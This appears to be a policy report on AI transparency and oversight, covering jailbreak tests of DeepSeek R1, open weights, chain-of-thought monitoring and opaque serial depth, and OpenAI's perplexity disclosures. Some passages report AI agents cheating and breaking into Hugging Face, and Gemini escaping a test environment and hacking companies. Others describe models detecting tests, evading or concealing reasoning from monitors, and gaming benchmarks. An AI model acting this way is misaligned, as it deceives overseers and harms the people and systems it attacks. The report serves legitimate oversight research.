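CAISI is not a neutral judge. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates." Some of its tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. But the choice of questions alone can't explain a difference as large as 94% versus 8%, and the difference fits DeepSeek's own admission that R1 is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Because the weights are public, anyone who suspects CAISI of bias can download the same models and try common jailbreaks on them.

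This comparison doesn't establish that open models are less secure than closed ones, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights and NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models. A separate score for gpt-oss would help show whether the weakness comes from openness or from how DeepSeek trained its models.

The evaluation also shows how open weights can help institutional oversight. The British lawmakers who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro had struggled to find out whether their government's own institute had tested it. Because DeepSeek's weights were open, the US government could test the foreign company's models without its permission and publish the results. But the government couldn't do anything about the copies already in use, and downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

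### What outsiders can test at each level of release

How much an outsider can check depends on which parts of a model the developer has released.

| Released | What outsiders can test | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Whether the method works on a model of their own | The developer's scores for its model |
| Paper and weights | Those scores, the model's weaknesses, and how easily retraining removes its refusals | What the model learned from |
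| Paper, weights, data and code | Whether the data contained test questions, and whether changing it changes the model's behaviour | How the developer uses the model and what incidents it has had |

R1 is in the middle row. An outsider can confirm that it scores about 80% on the 2024 AIME problems, but may wonder whether those problems were in its training data. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that this method misses reworded questions, so scores on tests published before 2024 could be too high. Someone with the training data could search for rewordings, but an outsider without it can only write new questions and see whether R1 does worse on them.

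Statements about data are similarly hard to verify. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it also licenses proprietary datasets from other firms. This is more than many companies reveal, but nobody outside the company can tell which datasets went into which model.

Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, goes further with its OLMo models by releasing their training data and code as well as their weights. A researcher who finds that OLMo gives bad medical advice can search for the documents it might have learned from. With enough computing power, they could retrain the model without those documents and see whether the advice improves. Outside researchers can't do that with R1, let alone Gemini. But OLMo isn't a frontier model, and what causes a problem in OLMo may not cause it in a much more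 capable system.

Even a fully open release covers only one model, so a company could release everything about its second-best model and still be hard to oversee.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta was for years the best-known American company to release its main models' weights. In a 2024 manifesto its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let society use AI "more evenly and safely." Time reported that Meta's strategy had put its competitors under financial pressure. People in AI safety had also criticized the strategy, saying that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to worse.

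Zuckerberg never promised to release everything, and he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make a model unsafe to open (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta moved from Llama to a new main model, Muse Spark. Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models, which implied that it had stopped. He gave an organisational reason for the timing, that Meta's new AI division was now up and running. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

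Muse Glimmer was the first open model in the new series. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released its weights in August and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks. People can download and alter Muse Glimmer, but Meta didn't release everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. That makes it about as open as R1, or less open if Meta explains less about its training.

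Zuckerberg set out the reasoning in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He thinks it's a mistake to look for a technical way to make one superintelligent system good for everybody, because people want conflicting things and any single system would have to favour some people over others. He argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, a balance of power he calls "the foundation of safety," so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence.

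He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix holes in their own systems. He adds that companies dealing with incidents like the one at Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

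On this view, the worst thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself. Stix and colleagues were similarly worried about secret AI research, but recommended that companies tell governments about their internal systems, which doesn't require releasing weights. Zuckerberg likewise wants leading laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that it can protect critical systems before release.

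That could improve oversight, because the government would see models earlier than it usually does. But Zuckerberg opposes fixed reviews that would make companies wait, and says slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. Under his plan, the government could learn what a model can do but would have little power to stop its release.

Meta's other check is its own board, whose independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to Zuckerberg alone. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors would be reviewing the decisions of the person with the most influence over who sits on the board. The essay also doesn't commit Meta to publishing the criteria or the reviews. Without them, outsiders wouldn't know why the board had approved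 a model.

### Copies that nobody can recall or watch

The lawyer example works because opposing sides in a lawsuit benefit about equally from better lawyers. Biological weapons are different, since giving everyone the ability to design a virus doesn't give everyone protection from it. Zuckerberg accepts that biology needs other defences. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He says that if harmful cases start to appear, "we should adjust our strategy."

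A company can add a filter to a model that runs on its own computers, block a user or switch the model off, but it can't do any of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. Meta could stop releasing new models after an attack, but the attacker would still have the old one. The case for waiting to see what goes wrong is therefore much weaker for open weights than for any other way of distributing AI, and Zuckerberg doesn't address this difference.

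Downloaded copies are also hard to monitor. Zuckerberg says laboratories should help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but a company has no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. For its hosted models, Meta plans a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users ask. Users have good reasons to want this, but it would also keep Meta from noticing that someone had spent a month asking about pathogens.

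Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models are also vulnerable, because people jailbreak them and competitors can train on their outputs, a practice called distillation that Zuckerberg wants to protect. They are right, so keeping weights private gains time but doesn't guarantee safety. However, a company that discovers a jailbreak in a model it hosts can quickly fix it for every user.

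Critics objected to the essay's whole approach. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that the essay's most worrying feature was its attempt to turn AI safety into a question of who has power, when the first question is whether people can control these systems at all. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment," and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

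Zuckerberg does discuss losing control, so Platformer's objection isn't quite fair to him. He expects many agents with different goals to check one another, and thinks people won't adopt agents they can't trust. But agents from the same laboratory might all have the same fault, and then even a billion of them would offer no protection. He also concedes that if AI systems can improve themselves, one of them might get 100 times as much out of its computing power. If a system with 2% of the world's computing power did this while everyone else's didn't improve, it would have the equivalent of 200 units against their 98. Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta and others to build enough computing power that people direct most of it. Releasing weights does little to help with this, because people who download a model still need chips to run it.

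His argument is most convincing for improving software security and for preventing one company from having the only capable system. Neither goal requires releasing a model's weights before outsiders have tested whether it could help people develop biological weapons.

### How much time overseers have

If the best open models trail the best closed ones, overseers can use tests of closed models to learn what capabilities anyone will later be able to download. The lag is roughly how long overseers have to prepare.

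R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test, slightly above the 79.2% scored by a version of OpenAI's o1 dated only a month before R1's release. OpenAI had offered an early version of o1 since September 2024, so DeepSeek probably took closer to four months to catch up in mathematics. R1 still trailed o1 in other areas, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The difference in scores doesn't directly measure how many months DeepSeek was behind, but it suggests that overseers had more time to prepare for open models that could hack than for open models that could do competition mathematics.

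Both comparisons are old for this industry. More recently, Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that companies copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable." He was arguing against rules that would slow American companies down, so he had a reason to make leads sound short. But if he is even roughly right, a regulator who plans on having a year will probably have less time.

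Late reporting shortens the time overseers have to prepare before an open model matches a closed one. Suppose the open model catches up four months after the closed one is released. If the developer publishes its safety tests on the day of release, overseers have all four months. Google took about three months to publish its longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a similar delay here would leave overseers one month. A six-month embargo would leave them no time. A government that had access to the closed model two months before release would have six months.

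Whether a few months' notice is enough depends on the danger. If a model is good at finding software flaws, programmers would have time to patch many of them. Developing a vaccine, or getting every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders, may well take longer.

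## The DeepMind Institute and its case for readable AI reasoning

The DeepMind Institute, which Google launched on 16 September 2026, publishes essays about AGI. It isn't a shared programme for building AGI, and it doesn't let outsiders download and test Gemini, as anyone can with DeepSeek's R1. A company risks much less by publishing an essay than by releasing weights or unflattering test results. But one of the Institute's first essays promotes a measurement from which regulators could learn something important about any frontier model, including Google's.

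### Who runs it and what it publishes

The institute's directors are Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, all senior Google figures. Legg is also the managing editor, and Manyika oversees Google's research and labs. Constantin reports that researchers at Google, DeepMind and in the wider research community can write for the institute, and Infobae reports that it also hopes to attract specialists from other fields. The directors expect that contributors "will not always agree." According to Curi, they say they created the institute because society needs a broad debate to reach a consensus about AGI.

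One of the first essays evaluates eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI might cause. Another, by Stephen Cave, proposes "a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope." The institute also republished a plan for testing frontier models that Hassabis had posted on X in July. It has since added at least two essays about groups of AI agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. The other essay is about cheaters and whistleblowers among agents, also the subject of a DeepMind research paper that month, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*

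The DeepMind Institute calls its pieces conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view." This lets authors recommend things that Google doesn't want to do, but Google can also ignore their recommendations. Google doesn't appear to have published the institute's budget, or any rule protecting essays that its executives dislike. It also doesn't seem to have promised that the institute will publish the kind of technical results that DeepMind's embargo delayed.

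The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, instead publishes technical briefs in its own name. A brief from a group of competitors can help establish a norm, but it probably contains only what they can all accept, whereas two people who sign an essay can be more specific. The Sentient Foundation, which no large AI company runs, offers $42 million in grants and investments rather than a platform.

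### Hassabis's plan for testing models

Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. In it, he proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The policy proposal doesn't commit Google to anything.

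1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether its weights are open or closed. All other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Developers help to design the tests at first. Eventually the body writes its own and doesn't show them to developers.
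4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the US.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) mentioned this power in its opening sentence, understandably, since the head of an AI laboratory was proposing a body that might slow his own laboratory down. In September Legg said that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier releases without pausing them was "worth considering."

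The review would be most valuable for open weights, because little can be done about them after release. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so during the voluntary phase a developer could hand over a model the night before release and still comply. A company that kept its best model for its own research might never have to submit it. Stix and colleagues worried about this case in their report on secret, automated research.

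Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to tailor their models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the tests. A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter complained that one person's "opaque and adaptive" is another person's "unaccountable and corrupt." The body could partly solve this by publishing each test once it retires it. Hassabis expects it to update its tests perhaps every quarter, so the public would learn what a pass had meant after a delay of only a few months.

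Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the US Senate for pre-release testing in 2023, liked the plan. He writes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the White House already does some testing of this kind, but without the transparency or independence he considers critical. He was especially pleased that Hassabis wants independent experts on the board, because the government and large technology companies have conflicts of interest, particularly while the government is considering taking a stake in AI companies. The plan's funding also creates a conflict of interest. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, since the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. A compulsory levy would be safer than contributions that a company could reduce after a bad result, but Hassabis doesn't say which he has in mind.

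It's also unclear whether anyone knows how to write some of the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to take control from people. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, she writes, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit results before they have settled how to measure the risk. Hassabis's plan partly meets this objection, because passing becomes compulsory only after the tests have proved effective. Tests for hacking could reach that point fairly soon, but tests for deception might take years, and a pass in the meantime could falsely reassure a regulator.

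If Bratton and colleagues are right about societies of agents, testing one model at a time will miss some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shared cheating techniques with one another, which a test of a single agent wouldn't have shown.

### Why it helps to read a model's reasoning

Hassabis spends half a sentence on readable reasoning, listing it among the practices that the standards body should check for. Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, and Anca Dragan devote an essay to it, *The case for reasoning transparency*, in which they call the chain of thought a window into a model's reasoning.

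Suppose an AI agent copies a folder from a company's server to an outside address. A monitor that sees only this action can't tell whether it is a backup or a theft. If the monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought, and the agent has just written there that a user asked for an off-site copy, the monitor can check whether any user did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring chains of thought can be "far more effective" than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

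Readable reasoning also helps people interpret safety tests. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its programming tool. A regulator who sees a good score on that test should ask whether the model behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test, and might not know to ask this without the readable reasoning.

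Shah, Dragan and Legg had all signed an earlier statement of the case, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper was written by 41 researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. It describes chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but imperfect, and warns that the opportunity might be fragile. It recommends that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's visible reasoning and actions.

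"Imperfect" is fair, because models don't write down everything that influences them. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. (Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures counted as faithful more than half of the explanations that this test had counted as unfaithful.)

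Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead author, thinks people make too much of results like these. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he says researchers focus too much on tasks that a model can do without any chain of thought, where the written reasoning may be just for show. On a sufficiently difficult task, he argues, a transformer has to use the text as working memory. This is a good reply if the misbehaviour that matters most is difficult, as planning a long, covert attack probably is. But taking a small shortcut on a programming task is easy enough that the chain of thought may not mention it.

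In a simulation, Britain's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't explain in its system card why the monitor got worse or say how many records the comparison covered, so it would be a mistake to generalise from the result. The monitor may have dismissed some real violations because the chain of thought gave a plausible explanation for them. A developer could guard against this by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, and investigating if either raises an alarm. Together they would miss no more than 19% of the violations in this case, but would produce more false alarms. In other situations, researchers have found problems in the reasoning that weren't visible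 in the actions, so giving up on reading it would be an overreaction.

### Opaque serial depth

Korbak's argument depends on whether a model needs to write down its reasoning. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind lancia il DeepMind Institute sull’AGI*, Shah and Dragan suggest measuring this by how much processing a model can do without producing steps a person can understand. A model that can do more of this processing is harder to supervise.

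Shah had already helped make this idea precise. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

Serial depth counts only steps that have to wait for one another. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row, so the serial depth is seven. You could instead add four pairs at once, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two numbers. This still takes seven additions, but the serial depth is three.

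In *Opaque serial depth*, japhba recounts Shah's description of today's transformers as wide but shallow. A transformer does an enormous number of calculations side by side, but the data pass through a limited stack of layers, perhaps about 100 in a modern frontier model. The model then writes a token, which is a word or part of one, and starts again at the bottom of the stack with that token added to the text. A line of reasoning too long for one pass through the layers therefore has to pass through the text.

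If a task takes *N* layers of processing in a row, and the model can do *D* layers before it writes a token, it has to write at least *N*/*D* − 1 tokens along the way, rounded up. For a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers, a model with 100 layers has to write at least nine tokens, a model with 200 needs at least four, and a model with 1,000 needs none. Real chains of thought are usually much longer than these minimums, but training can't shorten them any further than that.

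A developer can increase the depth without making the model bigger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a model with four layers. Data normally pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is four. Now suppose the model sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2 twice before going on to layer 4. The path becomes 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4, and the depth is eight. This kind of loop is called recurrence. (Counting whole layers is a simplification, since each layer contains several steps.)

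The effect is much larger if hidden results can also pass sideways from one token to the next. japhba compares two models with *L* layers, each writing a text of *T* tokens. The model with only the usual upward path has a depth of about *L*, while the one that adds the sideways path has a depth of about *L* + *T*. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the depth rises from about 100 to about 10,100. The second model might still write 10,000 tokens of readable text, but it would no longer need them to reason.

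Opaque serial depth works better as a warning sign than as a safety score. If the depth is low, long reasoning has to pass through the model's text, but that text may still be dishonest. A high depth removes one reason to think the model can't hide anything, but doesn't show that it is hiding something. A regulator would therefore still want tests of how well monitors do in practice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models with open weights. Other researchers can check those figures because they can see how Gemma is built. To do the same for Gemini or GPT-6 Astra, they would need Google and OpenAI to disclose much more about the designs.

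### What OpenAI adopted and what it gave up

OpenAI did several of the things a reader of the position paper might have hoped for. It developed and published evaluations of monitorability. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also began reporting in its system cards how well a model can deliberately control its own chain of thought, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A low score is good because it suggests that the model can't easily disguise its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% on chains of thought 10,000 characters long.

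The study behind this measure, by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, introduced an open-source set of more than 14,000 test tasks. Other companies' models scored from 0.1% (R1) to 36.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A regulator could use the same tasks to compare companies without relying on tests each company chose.

The industry also agreed on a design preference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in January 2026, advises developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal," until researchers have other, similarly effective ways to see inside a model.

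OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *Caution*, an opinion piece in Mint, says that Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth." It also says that OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its ability to monitor the model had "decreased" from the previous one. The piece accuses Sam Altman of starting a more dangerous race, because a model that doesn't spell out all its reasoning can be cheaper to run.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed the position paper in 2025. He answered the critics by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4." Astral Codex Ten interprets him as arguing that developers have been adding layers for years, that nobody complained, and that looping existing layers is no worse than adding new ones. On this view, an extremely deep model would be dangerous, but Astra is not that deep.

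Doubling a model's depth through recurrence roughly halves the minimum number of tokens it has to write, which still leaves a monitor plenty to read on a very long task. Unbounded looping would be much worse for monitoring, but according to Astral Codex Ten, developers can't currently train a model to reason that way.

But it discloses little. OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders know only that one undisclosed number is at most about twice another, and they can't check even that. The argument also doesn't explain why monitoring got worse, which is what overseers most need to know.

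OpenAI has since compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can more often solve hard problems without writing out the steps in detail. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI attributed the loss of transparency partly to the models' growing ability, and partly to design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. The researchers added that a model's ability to change its chain of thought doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. In some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection.

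The cost of computing may be the hardest of these causes to deal with. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes do as well as a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to match the stronger one. A company that handles millions of requests would pay for that extra computing on each one, and its competitors might not. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, using the smaller model is a precaution that slows a team down, and a team with a small lead is predicted to drop it.

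Publication seems to have changed what OpenAI measures and reports more than what it builds. Even the change in measurement may have had other causes, since several of the position paper's authors worked at OpenAI and might have developed the tests anyway. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers only to "consider" monitorability, so OpenAI could decide that better or cheaper reasoning was worth making the model harder to monitor and still have followed the advice. However, OpenAI did tell the public that its monitoring had got worse for a particular system, which gave critics something specific to argue about soon after the release.

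### What a regulator could ask for

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has taken DeepMind's idea further. Its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report regularly how far their designs might let a model reason without showing it, or let copies of a model communicate without readable text. Someone outside the company would verify the information. Redwood suggests that companies report opaque serial depth, because it reveals relatively little about a design, though a company could choose another way to be transparent. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, also from Redwood, turns the definition into a specific measure that companies could report.

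This is close to how publication is supposed to help oversight. DeepMind published a definition, and an outside group built a practical proposal on it without needing DeepMind's permission. But the proposal only matters if developers accept it or a regulator requires it, and neither has happened yet.

A regulator could require companies to disclose the number or set a limit on it. Disclosure is easier to justify. A single figure would help a competitor much less than a full description of the design, and if that is still a concern, a verifier can see the details in confidence. A limit would do more to stop developers from competing to make models less readable. But nobody knows at what depth monitoring stops working, and a company under a limit has a reason to keep the number low whether or not the reasoning stays readable. Starting with verified disclosure seems right, especially if companies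 also report how many planted violations their monitors catch. Regulators could then learn whether the two figures are correlated before setting a limit.

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought. It argues that if the public could read this reasoning, developers would be under pressure to clean it up, and the text might become less faithful to what the model was doing. Companies also have a commercial reason to agree, since competitors could train models on the published reasoning. The Forum's argument is still good, and this is an unusual case where publishing more could make technical oversight worse.

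The alternative is to show full chains of thought to trusted evaluators, in which case the terms of access matter a lot. OpenAI temporarily asked Britain's AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor from the same company could miss problems that an outside evaluator was meant to find.

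Courts may need readable reasoning as well. In *Suspicious Minds: Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability* (Winter, 2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that gains in capability mustn't reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. When an AI agent breaks into a server, its chain of thought may be the best evidence of whether it was following instructions, breaking in as a means to another goal, or making a mistake. Those possibilities might call for different remedies, and the server's records may not distinguish between them.

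### Public reasoning or lobbying

A friendly reader of the DeepMind Institute would say that Google is making its thinking public. The authors sign their essays and give reasons, so anyone can reply. Some of their recommendations, such as compulsory testing and a coordinated slowdown, could constrain Google itself. TecnoAndroid reports that the institute also intends to host ideas that conflict with Google's and DeepMind's strategies. If people at Google are going to tell politicians how to regulate AI anyway, it's better that everyone else can read what they think.

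A sceptic would say that the institute gives a company facing regulation a respectable way to influence that regulation. Google executives run the institute, and one of them chooses what it publishes. The disclaimer lets Google benefit from a thoughtful essay without following its recommendations. Hassabis's standards body would start with voluntary reviews and tests designed in consultation with the companies it tests, and the industry would provide most of its money. The essay on readable reasoning came out the same month Google's main competitor released a model with less readable reasoning.

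The last of these suspicions is the weakest. Shah and Dragan signed the position paper fourteen months before the institute's launch, so they didn't invent the argument to embarrass OpenAI. Hassabis's plan also lacks a common sign of self-interest, a rule that mainly burdens small competitors. The plan exempts every model below the frontier and gives open-source representatives seats on the board.

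The sceptic has a stronger case about what the institute's essays leave out. They discuss AGI in general, but overseers most need facts about particular systems. O'Keefe and Winter recount that Gemini broke out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several companies, an incident that The New York Times covered two days after the institute's launch. A detailed account of how that happened would be more useful to a regulator than even an excellent essay on utopianism.

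How much an essay's origin matters depends on its content. Opaque serial depth means the same thing whoever publishes it, so Redwood could use the definition without trusting Google. But when an author claims that the industry should pay for its own regulator, readers have to judge the claim partly on the author's experience, and the author's employer has a lot at stake.

Google could settle some of the doubt with little effort by letting an outside expert calculate the opaque serial depth of its newest Gemini model and publish the number, even if it is worse than Astra's.

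## OpenAI and Anthropic: publishing measures of their own progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its base models predict text, which AI companies usually treat as trade secrets. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before a company teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thought the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He also proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

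Anthropic had published its own measure in September, the share of its AI research that Claude leads. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote. All three disclosures reveal something about a company's progress without explaining its methods, but outsiders can check some much better than others.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it on a piece of text, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually did come next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

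exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

OpenAI reports the part inside the brackets, the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. A lower number means better predictions.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the negative log-probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, and the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. (Any base gives the same perplexity if the exponential uses it too.)

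Pachocki equivalently describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a token of probability 1/8 in about 3 bits. This text would therefore take about 6 bits, and a model that predicted it better would produce a smaller file. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that the other methods mostly make use of it.

### OpenAI's scores

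Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the abilities that Pachocki associates with each score.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model Pachocki doesn't name | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
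| 0.68 to 0.70 | An extrapolation | Further abilities, which OpenAI can't predict |

These differences are larger than they look. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the average (geometric mean) probability that its models gave the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Over 1,000 tokens, an improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about 10⁶⁵ times as likely.

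OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but Pachocki says groundbreaking results began only with the model at about 0.76. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly. People have often overlooked simple ideas in that field for years, so AI might find a great many improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027." Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, described the process as a loop in which clever ideas lower the number, a lower number means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas.

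The trend in OpenAI's scores may be more useful to overseers than any single score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and are better still for OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A regulator who had looked only at OpenAI's products would have had trouble telling that progress in the base models had stalled and then sped up.

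According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little of this text, and a few unusual lines can move the average in a small test. If the negative log-probability has a standard deviation of 1.5 across tokens, which is a guess, the standard error is 0.015 for a test of 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 for a test of a million. Real errors would be larger because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Pachocki expects new abilities within a window only 0.02 wide, so a limit there would need a large test.

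Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, was concerned that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Newer models train more on code, so they could get better at predicting code without improving much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the three scores correlated strongly. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models.

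### Comparing one company with another

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the example above, the model needed 6 bits for three tokens, which gave a perplexity of 4. If another company's tokenizer splits the same text into six shorter tokens, and its model also needs 6 bits in total, that model averages 1 bit per token. Its perplexity is then 2, although it predicted the text no better.

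Laboratories can avoid this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes. If the text is 12 bytes long, both models need 0.5 bits per byte. A log-perplexity *L* in natural logarithms converts as follows:

bits per byte = (*L* / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes).

A log-perplexity of 0.82 comes to about 0.30 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long, and 0.39 if it is three.

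The tokenizer might even distort OpenAI's own curve. With GPT-4o, OpenAI increased its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, which might explain part of the stall after GPT-4.

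Microsoft soon ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, called Microsoft's access to the text a special case and said that comparing other laboratories will require different test sets and might require measuring in bits per byte.

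Competitors could reasonably object to a test made of OpenAI's code. OpenAI's models may have trained on other code from the company, written with the same libraries and coding habits, which would help them even if they had never seen the test. Keeping the test private reduces the risk that its text ends up in training data, but outsiders then have to trust OpenAI about its scores and about whether it kept the text out of training.

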